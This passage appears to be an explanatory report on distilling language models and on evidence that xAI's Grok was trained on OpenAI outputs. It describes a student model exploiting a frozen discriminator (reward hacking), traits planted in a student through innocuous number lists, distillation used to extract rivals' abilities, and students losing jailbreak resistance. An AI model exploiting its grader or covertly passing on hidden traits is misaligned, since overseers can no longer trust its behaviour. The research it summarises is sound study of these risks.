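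Hinton and his co-authors thought that much of what a large model has learned is contained in these small probabilities. An image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, so its probabilities show which 2s look like which other digits.

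The student's training loss has two parts:

$$L = T^2 \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right) \;-\; \lambda \log q^{(1)}(\text{correct answer})$$

The teacher's probabilities are $p$, the student's are $q$, and the superscript is the temperature. The first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and grows the more they differ. The second part is ordinary cross-entropy on the known correct answer. Hinton and his co-authors got their best results when the weight on this second part, $\lambda$, was fairly small.

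The factor $T^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The loss pushes on each of the student's scores by $(q_i - p_i)/T$. If the student starts by giving each of the three words a probability of one third, the push on "cup" is 0.53 at $T = 1$ but only 0.17 at $T = 2$. Multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ raises it to 0.66, so the developer can change the temperature without greatly changing the balance between the two parts.

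An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's probabilities. The small network made 146 errors on the test set when trained normally, and the large one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They tuned that correction on the test set itself, which inflates the figure a little, but the small network could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the probability the large one gave to "3" for images of other digits.

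### What a customer can do with text alone

A customer who sends "She poured the coffee into a" to a closed model usually gets back "cup" without the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The standard solution is sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's whole answers as if people had written them. Kim and Rush (2016) developed this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*.

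A recent example used one of OpenAI's own models as the teacher. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, worked at Microsoft and compared this standard method with a new one of theirs. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts. They took 200,000 from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Obtain answers. They sent each prompt to GPT-5-Chat and stored its reply.
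3. Filter. They started from a cleaned version of the collection. For mathematics or code, a developer can also check each answer automatically and throw out the wrong ones.
4. Fine-tune, which means continuing to train a model that already works. They passed over the data three times, in about 2,400 small updates.

In the last step, training minimises the negative log-probability of the teacher's words. If the prompt is $x$ and the teacher's answer is $y$, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on, the loss is

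$$-\log q(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the part of the answer before token $t$. Each update makes the teacher's actual words a little more probable under the student, and the prompt's own words don't count.

This looks cruder than matching probabilities, but it has the same goal. For any answer, $-\log q(y \mid x)$ equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$ plus $\log\,[p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)]$. Averaging over the answers that the teacher would write gives

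$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term on the right, $H(p)$, is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Training the student can't change it, so reducing the loss reduces the KL divergence.

In the coffee example, suppose the student gives "cup", "mug" and "bowl" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.69 when the teacher writes "cup", 1.20 when it writes "mug" and 1.61 when it writes "bowl". Weighted by how often the teacher writes each word, the average loss is about 0.77, of which 0.44 is the teacher's entropy and 0.33 is the KL divergence. A customer who never sees the teacher's probabilities can still estimate this average by averaging the loss over enough of its answers. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise says that sampled text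 is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective.

A customer who receives the probabilities can learn from one request that "mug" is a decent second choice and "bowl" a poor one, but a customer who receives only text would have to repeat the request dozens of times to learn that. Long answers almost never share the same words up to a given point, so the student model gets one example of what to write there and has to infer the alternatives from similar passages elsewhere. Training therefore takes more data, and the training signal is noisier.

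The equation also assumes that the answers are a fair sample of what the teacher writes, and filtering breaks that assumption. A student trained only on answers that passed a check learns to imitate the teacher's better answers, which is presumably what the developer wants. Kim and Rush didn't use fair samples either. They trained the student on the most probable teacher translation that a search procedure could find. This worked well, even though in one measurement the teacher assigned such translations an average probability of only 1.3%. In another variant, they took 35 candidate translations from the teacher and kept the one closest to a human translation.

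*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper about models that operate websites, distinguishes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its phrasing and tone. A developer might prefer to separate the two, but a student trained on the teacher's text has to learn both, and much of a small student's training goes toward learning the style.

Text has one practical advantage over probabilities, which is that a student can always break the teacher's text into its own tokens. Companies split words into tokens differently, so two models' probabilities may not refer to the same units.

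### Reasoning traces and summaries

Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the student's developer can get the full trace, the method stays the same, and the student learns to produce both the trace and the answer. Thinking Machines trained a smaller model this way on 400,000 prompts, using a public dataset of traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model.

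The trace helps because a language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. A student trained on traces learns to work through the steps of a hard problem first, instead of jumping straight to the result as it would have to if trained on bare answers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a defence based on this, in which GPT-4o rewrites each trace so that every intermediate conclusion comes before the reasoning for it. People can still follow the rewritten trace, perhaps more easily, but it is hard for a student to learn from.

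Closed models generally don't show their reasoning traces. The APIs for Claude and OpenAI's models instead return a short summary, usually written by a cheaper, less capable model, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). A developer can train a student model on the summary, but most of the steps are missing, so the student would learn roughly what order to tackle a problem in and much less about how to carry out each part.

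Some researchers have another model write the missing reasoning. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), that model receives a question and its reference answer, and writes a first-person monologue that reaches the answer as if for the first time, without revealing that it already had it. The student then trains on the monologue. This reasoning is invented and may be quite unlike the teacher's. *RECAST* (2026) describes a similar method and treats its reconstructed traces only as a proxy. It tests whether they agree with the answer and help the student, rather than assuming that fluent reasoning is faithful.

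### Scoring the student's own attempts

A weakness of all these methods is that the student is trained only to continue text the teacher wrote. When it is used, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that training on the teacher's answers hasn't taught it how to recover from. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

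*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an older result on how bad this can get. If a learner makes errors at a small rate $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, its total error over $T$ steps (here $T$ is a length, not a temperature) can grow with $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total error.

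On-policy distillation deals with this by reversing who writes. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads it and reports, for each token, how probable it would have found that token at that point. The developer subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's, and the difference becomes a penalty. The student then updates to make heavily penalised tokens less likely, and the cycle starts again with new attempts. On average the penalty equals the KL divergence taken in the other direction:

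$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

In the coffee example, a student that gives "bowl" a probability of 0.2 and then writes it gets a penalty of about 2.5, because the teacher gave that word only 0.02. Writing "cup" gets a reward of 0.55. The average penalty is 0.51, compared with 0.33 for the KL divergence in the original direction. The two directions favour different students because the reversed one penalises a student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, rather than for missing things the teacher might write.

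Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student did the arithmetic without accounting for the melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written. A right-or-wrong grade would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

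Developers now use this method widely. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers, as models trained with it. They also found that a better teacher doesn't always help. In one experiment, they distilled a larger model into a smaller one from the same family that had already improved through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The larger model scored slightly higher on the tests, but the student got worse, falling to about its level before reinforcement learning. It had replaced its own way of working through problems with the teacher's, which worked less well for a model of its size.

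### When the teacher is the company's own model

On-policy distillation in this form needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A company that owns the teacher can get them, as can anyone using an open-weight model, but a customer of a closed model usually can't.

This is a large part of the difference between distilling a rival's model and distilling one's own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A lab that owns the teacher can read its full reasoning traces, train the student to match its probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and have it score as many of the student's attempts as the lab's computing power allows. The two models often share a vocabulary too. The lab can also retrain the teacher to teach better. Song and Zheng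 describe methods that first train the teacher to continue sensibly from a student's mistakes, which the teacher would rarely make itself.

The owner can also choose which teacher to use, and the strongest isn't necessarily the best. Song and Zheng cite experiments that kept the student's size and amount of training fixed. Improving the teacher helped up to a point, and then made the student worse.

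A teacher model's owner already has the ability and wants it in a cheaper model, while an outsider usually wants an ability that its own models lack, and its student may be as large as the teacher. In one respect, a rival's model can therefore be a more useful teacher than the outsider's own. Li and colleagues found that students gained little from a bigger model produced by the same training process, but much more from one that had since learned something new. Their experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so it's uncertain how far the finding applies to a model like Grok.

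### Working around the missing probabilities

Researchers have found several ways to train a student model on its own attempts using only text from the teacher. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), the student writes full answers, the developer cuts them off at random points, and the teacher finishes them. The student then trains on examples that begin with its own writing.

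Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method in *SODA*. Before training the student, they give it and the teacher the same questions, and they assume that the teacher's answer is nearly always better. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, training raises the probability of each teacher answer relative to the student's original one, so the student learns what to avoid as well as what to copy. The assumption is reasonable in their tests, where the teacher is GPT-5 and the student has 3 to 14 billion parameters, but it would be much less safe for two models of similar ability.

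The new method that Ye and colleagues tested at Microsoft trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, and its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the discriminator ranks the teacher's answers further above the student's. The student gets the discriminator's score as its reward, so it improves by becoming harder to tell apart from GPT-5-Chat. Both have to keep learning. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 updates, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's.

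In this setup, GPT-5-Chat only supplied sample answers, and the developers built the judge that did the grading. They could instead have used a rival's model to grade, which would make it harder to say what counts as training.

### When validation becomes training

A developer can show a rival's model a question and the student model's answer, and ask it to score the answer out of ten. To an outsider, the request looks the same whether the developer uses the score to train the student or only to measure its performance without changing it.

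xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's announcement of that model, has a clear example. xAI ran a public test of emotional intelligence, with 45 role-playing scenarios, whose rules prescribe Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. Claude marked Grok's answers and xAI published the score. That is validation in the ordinary sense, and plenty of developers do it.

Developers can also use the marks to choose which version of the student to keep. Ye and colleagues saved a copy of their student every 50 updates and, among those whose answers were an acceptable length, kept the one that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest. The scores didn't change any of the copies, and their influence on the result was weak, because choosing one of about 48 copies passes on less information than six yes-or-no answers can carry (six bits). Most developers would call this validation, and that seems right, although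 a company that repeated it every week for a year would end up with a model shaped somewhat by the judge's preferences.

Suppose the student generates eight answers to each of 200,000 prompts, a rival's model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the student trains on those. The student generated all the answers, but this is still training on the rival model's choices, which carry up to three bits per prompt, or 600,000 bits in total, and change the student's parameters.

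Reinforcement learning makes the link more direct. The student writes an answer $y$, the judge gives it a mark $r(x, y)$, and training adjusts the student to raise its average mark, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x, y)]$. Developers call a judge used this way a reward model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek used Claude like this, through grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". A mark contains much less information than a written answer and can't show the student a solution the student would never have found, but training on marks can still make the student favor the kinds of answers the judge rates highly.

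xAI did use reward models for Grok 4.1. Its announcement describes new methods for using "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to improve qualities such as style and helpfulness, which have no checkable right answer. It doesn't name those models. They may well have been versions of Grok, so this isn't evidence that xAI trained on a rival's grades, but it does show that by November 2025 the company had the machinery to do so.

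Validation becomes training when the marks affect the student's parameters, either as rewards or by deciding which examples it trains on. Some people wouldn't call this distillation because they reserve the word for copying answers or probabilities. Musk's definition was broader. In WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, he tells Savitt that distillation means using one AI model to train another. By that definition, rewards from a GPT model would count, but a published test score wouldn't.

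WIRED reports that Musk first answered "Partly", then made his remark about validation in reply to a separate, broader question about whether OpenAI's technology had played any part in developing xAI. If that order is right, he wasn't correcting "Partly", and the remark could refer either to harmless testing or to using a GPT model's grades in training.

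## How much does a developer gain by distilling a rival's model?

A developer gains most from distillation where its own model is weak and the rival's is strong. A small model can learn much of a larger one's skill at mathematics or programming from text that might cost tens of thousands of dollars. The gains shrink once the smaller model is well trained, and distillation sometimes makes it worse. Researchers have mostly tested small models, so applying their results to Grok involves some guesswork.

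### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and reported that they had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, largely ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

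On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, though, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text the researchers added. The crowd workers had been rewarding the imitations' style. When asked about a machine-learning algorithm, the best imitation gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

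Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about Wikipedia-style facts, and a model fine-tuned on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. They concluded that a developer would do better to improve its base model than to collect more imitation data.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The pessimistic half of that conclusion looked weaker by January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built R1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and had fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 of R1's answers. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares one of them with a model of the same size that the company trained without a teacher model, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

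| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Zero, full size, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

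Training on R1's answers improved the smaller model far more than reinforcement learning did. The last row is more relevant to a company like xAI. R1-Zero, which is as large as R1 and learned to reason without examples from any teacher, almost matched R1 at mathematics and beat it at science. A large enough model can apparently develop much of this ability on its own, given enough computing power.

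The size of the advantage also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with a similar one from the French company Mistral. Averaged over several benchmarks, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.55 and its reinforcement-learning model scored 58.45. Mistral's gap was much smaller, with scores of 60.71 and 58.91. The two companies used different models, teachers and tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the gaps comes from Mistral having a better reinforcement learning method.

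DeepSeek could also give its students R1's full reasoning, which a customer of a closed model usually can't get. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested conditions closer to an outsider's. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On school-level word problems, the student's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. On harder mathematics it reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than full traces did.

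### Teaching a model to act as an agent

Much of the competition among AI companies is now over agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. A developer can record a rival's model doing such tasks and train on the recordings. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 recordings of two open-weight models doing software work. The best model trained on them resolved 61.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and 36.8% on a harder version of the test.

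The strongest model isn't always the best teacher for agents either. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same tasks at a computer's command line. They kept about 8,100 recordings of successful attempts from each model and trained the same two student models on each set. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

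| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude performed best on the tasks, but the student models trained on its output performed worst. Yang and colleagues think this is because Claude finished in a few steps with little checking, while DeepSeek's model regularly inspected files before changing them and checked them afterwards. A student can learn to check its work from these examples, but not whatever let Claude succeed without doing so. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8% when the researchers stopped it from learning from the turns in which DeepSeek's model inspected things. Training on 2,500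 of DeepSeek's failed attempts even produced a slightly better large student than training on Claude's 8,100 successes.

All of these student models performed far below their teachers, and a much larger student might be able to follow Claude's shortcuts. But xAI would not necessarily gain the most from OpenAI's strongest model.

### When the student is already good

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, tested a student model, Qwen3.5-9B, that its developer had already finished training. It scored 7.10 out of 100 on 172 hard programming problems. Ma trained a copy with reinforcement learning until it scored 14.65, then had this copy grade each token that a fresh Qwen3.5-9B wrote. After ten updates, the student averaged 13.55. Ma also tried two much stronger teachers, which scored 34.99 and 30.42, but with either one the student fell below 4. It had almost stopped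 reasoning, and its output dropped from about 57,000 tokens per problem to between 1,400 and 3,800.

That method needs the teacher's probabilities, so xAI probably couldn't have used it on a closed OpenAI model. Ma also fine-tuned the student on worked solutions, which an outsider could do with any teacher whose reasoning it can read. Solutions from the stronger of the two teachers left the student's average almost unchanged at 6.88, but the average of its best score in five attempts rose from 15.12 to 20.20. The student became more erratic, solving some problems it couldn't solve before and failing at others. Solutions from Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, cut the student's average to 0.33.

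Coding agents can get worse in the same way. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), training the same 9-billion-parameter student on a larger Qwen model's recorded runs lowered the student's scores on three benchmarks by 3.1, 1.4 and 2.5 points. The researchers deliberately kept the larger model's failed and unfinished runs, and a developer that filtered them out might have gotten better results.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) suggests that when distillation works, much of the gain may be that students more reliably solve problems they could already solve sometimes. The paper reports how often small models solved a mathematics problem on one try, and how often they solved it at least once in 32 or 48 tries. Distillation raised every student's average accuracy on a single try, but on every benchmark that accuracy stayed within the share of problems the student could already solve in many tries. One student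 also became clearly better on the hardest test even with many tries, so reliability doesn't explain all of the gain.

### Is the teacher's level a ceiling?

The teacher's performance seems to be close to an upper limit for a student that only imitates. None of the six models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers matched R1 on any reported benchmark, though they were much smaller. Ma's student was the same size as its successful teacher and recovered about 85% of the teacher's improvement, finishing 1.1 points behind.

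A distilled model can surpass its teacher, but it needs something besides the teacher's answers to do so. DeepSeek trained its distilled models without reinforcement learning and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Interconnects recalls when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus.

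### What it costs

Suppose a developer buys 800,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens. Those 1.6 billion tokens would cost $16,000. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at the same price. If each of the 800,000 answers were instead a stretch of agent work with 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Interconnects uses for its estimates, the total would be $80,000 to $200,000.

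Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It considers the figure very uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. If the figure is right, training Grok 4 cost about 30,000 times the $16,000.

This comparison makes distillation look much cheaper than it is, because the $16,000 doesn't cover everything a developer needs. The developer must already have a base model to fine-tune, and pretraining that model is a large part of the expense. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, of which only $10,000 went on creating examples for fine-tuning. Filtering also adds to the cost, since a developer that keeps one answer in four pays four times as much for each answer it uses. The developer also needs good prompts, which Nathan Lambert thinks are now often the hardest part to get (*How distillation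 is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). And it has to pay for failed runs, which seem common, judging by Ma's results.

The $490 million also leaves out computing used outside the final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of the research and development computing at three AI companies. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, and a rival model's answers might let a developer skip some of those.

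A more useful measure of the gain is how much compute distillation saves. Ma spent an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training the successful teacher by reinforcement learning, and about 57 passing most of its improvement to a new student model. The second step took about 1/22 as much compute, but it depended on the first. A company that distills a rival's model does only the second step, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher.

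Epoch AI guesses that distillation could cut the computing power needed to build a model with broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. The reduction can be much larger on a single benchmark, partly because developers can tune a distilled model to do well on particular tests.

### What else the student picks up

A student trains to reproduce whatever the teacher wrote, including its mistakes. *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that its students have probably inherited their teachers' systematic errors, though it doesn't measure this. If the teacher refused some prompts and the developer left those refusals in the training data, the student can also learn to refuse similar requests. Lambert gives the same explanation for students that call themselves by the teacher's name.

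A developer can search for unwanted text like this and delete it. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that some traits pass from a teacher model to a student through text in which nobody could see them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

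Cloud and colleagues found that a student generally picks up the teacher's preference only if both models come from the same base model. This is probably because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on its parameters. A student with nearly the same parameters can learn to reproduce those numbers by changing in the same direction, and so acquires the preference too. A model with different parameters would learn the numbers through different changes.

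Nief and colleagues think the effect is even more fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in 13% without them, compared with 9% before any training. These results don't fully settle the matter, because Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

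xAI says it trained Grok 4 in-house, so Grok presumably doesn't share a base model with any GPT model. If so, hidden traits of this kind probably didn't pass from one to the other, though OpenAI's errors and turns of phrase still could have.

### Does the student lose the teacher's safety behaviour?

Student models often end up less safe than their teachers. A student can lose its own safety training, but it never had its teacher's, so "lose" is a slightly misleading word for the difference.

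*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose Llama model on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. Given 50 harmful medical prompts, the original Llama gave unsafe answers to 23, Meditron to 33 and the fine-tuned model to 43. Because Meditron itself failed on two-thirds of the prompts, the experiment is a poor test of whether good safety behaviour transfers. It's more worrying that the fine-tuned model did much worse than the original Llama.

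*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of damage in several model families. Training on harmless tasks made the students better at those tasks but also more likely to help with harmful requests. This may be because the training data contained nothing to refuse, and so didn't reinforce the students' tendency to refuse. The experiments all used LoRA, and other models judged the answers, so the size of the effect might differ in a commercial model.

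Adding the teacher's safe answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make student models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by training them to imitate OpenAI's o1-mini. Only 3.1% of the attacks succeeded against o1-mini, but the students became less safe. The paper suggests that they may have magnified the teacher's few failures and lost some of their own earlier training.

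The damage can be repaired with more training. *DART* (2026) also found that the student acquired the teacher's reasoning without its restraint. It then identified the harmful answers and trained the student to correct them, and the final model was both more accurate and less toxic than the original. A large developer would normally do its own safety training after distillation. If Grok is less cautious than ChatGPT, that could just reflect what xAI wanted, and it is weak evidence about whether xAI distilled OpenAI's models.

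### What distillation could have done for Grok

Distillation could not have replaced Grok's pretraining, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models gained almost no general knowledge from ChatGPT's answers, and a few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of a frontier model's pretraining data. xAI also had to build the data centres and software for pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Musk said that xAI spent six to eight months rewriting its training software from scratch. OpenAI's outputs wouldn't have saved xAI much of that time.

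Distilling OpenAI's models could not have replaced most of Grok's reinforcement learning either. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes running this stage on 200,000 GPUs, at a scale comparable to pretraining. Interconnects points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. A GPT model could have graded some of Grok's answers, but xAI says it put a great deal of work into collecting problems whose answers it could check, and grading those doesn't require a rival's model.

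OpenAI's answers could have helped xAI most between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At this stage, a company fine-tunes its model on good example answers, so that it follows instructions and solves enough problems for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, calls this a cold start. The Zyphra developer thinks the large improvements come later, from reinforcement learning, and that a company without a teacher model can have its own model make many attempts and train it on the best ones. This wastes computing power, but xAI has plenty of it.

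xAI probably needed this help most in 2023, when it was new and had no good model of its own to write the examples. Later, a rival's answers would have been most useful when Grok was moving into a field where OpenAI was well ahead. Lambert expects distillation to matter less overall as companies put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. In either case, xAI would mainly have saved time, perhaps weeks or months of work on each new skill, though nobody has published a measurement that would confirm this.

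Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving concerns companies that are short of computing power. xAI is in nearly the opposite position. 凤凰网 reports, citing a SpaceX filing, that the supercomputer training Grok 5 also supplies computing to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Even so, Musk conceded in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so xAI still has a reason to want its rivals' answers, even if it has ample computing power to train without them.

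## What other evidence links Grok to OpenAI's models?

An xAI engineer acknowledged in December 2023 that some of OpenAI's text had got into Grok's training data, which he said was an accident. Later tests found that Grok writes a lot like OpenAI's models. But a model can pick up that style from the open web, from datasets others have published, or from answers its developer bought, and the published tests can't distinguish between these sources. Without Musk's testimony, the evidence would make deliberate distillation more likely than not, but it would be far from enough to prove it.

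### The refusals of December 2023

Soon after xAI released Grok widely, the chatbot began citing OpenAI when it refused requests. Security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot in which Grok turned down a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy", according to TNN Support's *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir by citing OpenAI usage policy*. Nairametrics reports that Grok directed another user to support@openai.com to report a problem.

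Winterbourne accused xAI of ripping off OpenAI's code base. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied on 9 December that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs", and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. In the reply, which Daily Dot quotes in full, he called the discovery "a huge surprise", said the problem was very rare, and promised that future versions of Grok wouldn't have it. He also said that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok". This addressed Winterbourne's accusation, but it doesn't rule out distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

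OpenAI posted a screenshot of Grok's reply with the caption "We have a lot in common". In his retort, Musk did not deny the similarity but said OpenAI had scraped Twitter for its own training data.

### Was it an accident?

Grok could have picked up OpenAI's name from ChatGPT conversations in its pretraining data. By late 2023 people had been posting these conversations online for a year, and pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever kind of text it has seen. If a conversation looks like one in which ChatGPT refused a request, OpenAI's name is a fairly likely continuation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a paper on models that misidentify themselves, similarly attributes models' claims of affiliation with OpenAI to how often their training data mentions the company.

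This explanation doesn't fit well with how chatbots learn to refuse, which is mostly during fine-tuning. If xAI had fine-tuned Grok on many refusals written for it, those should have outweighed the ones from the web. Either xAI used few such examples, which is plausible for a new company in a hurry, or some of its examples came from ChatGPT. Best of AI, summarising the news coverage, notes that some experts thought the second more likely, and that xAI may have used public datasets of ChatGPT's answers. In that case, xAI's engineers would have known the text came from ChatGPT, but they wouldn't have needed to buy it or send OpenAI any requests.

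Accidental contamination should be rare and mostly involve the kinds of ChatGPT text that people post, such as refusals and apologies. It should also affect other companies' models trained on the same web pages. A deliberately distilled model should resemble its teacher in ordinary answers too, including on subjects where little ChatGPT text is online.

But a developer could have found both kinds of reply in minutes by searching the fine-tuning examples for "OpenAI", so the refusals are better evidence that xAI was careless with its data than of where the data came from. They fit careless distillation somewhat better than bad luck, because of the point about fine-tuning.

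### Asking a model who made it

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models for this kind of slip. They asked each model up to 12 disguised questions about its identity, ten times per question, and followed up when a model was evasive. Another model judged the answers. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in almost none. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

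Nobody outside the companies knows which of the models were really distilled, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates. Krishna and Jain call their results correlative. A model can fail the test because of mentions on the web, and a little extra training can let a distilled model pass. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions, and the rate for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 74% to 14%. In 2023, xAI promised to fix the problem this test checks for, so Grok's good result is almost no evidence of whether xAI kept using OpenAI's outputs.

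### Recognising a model's style

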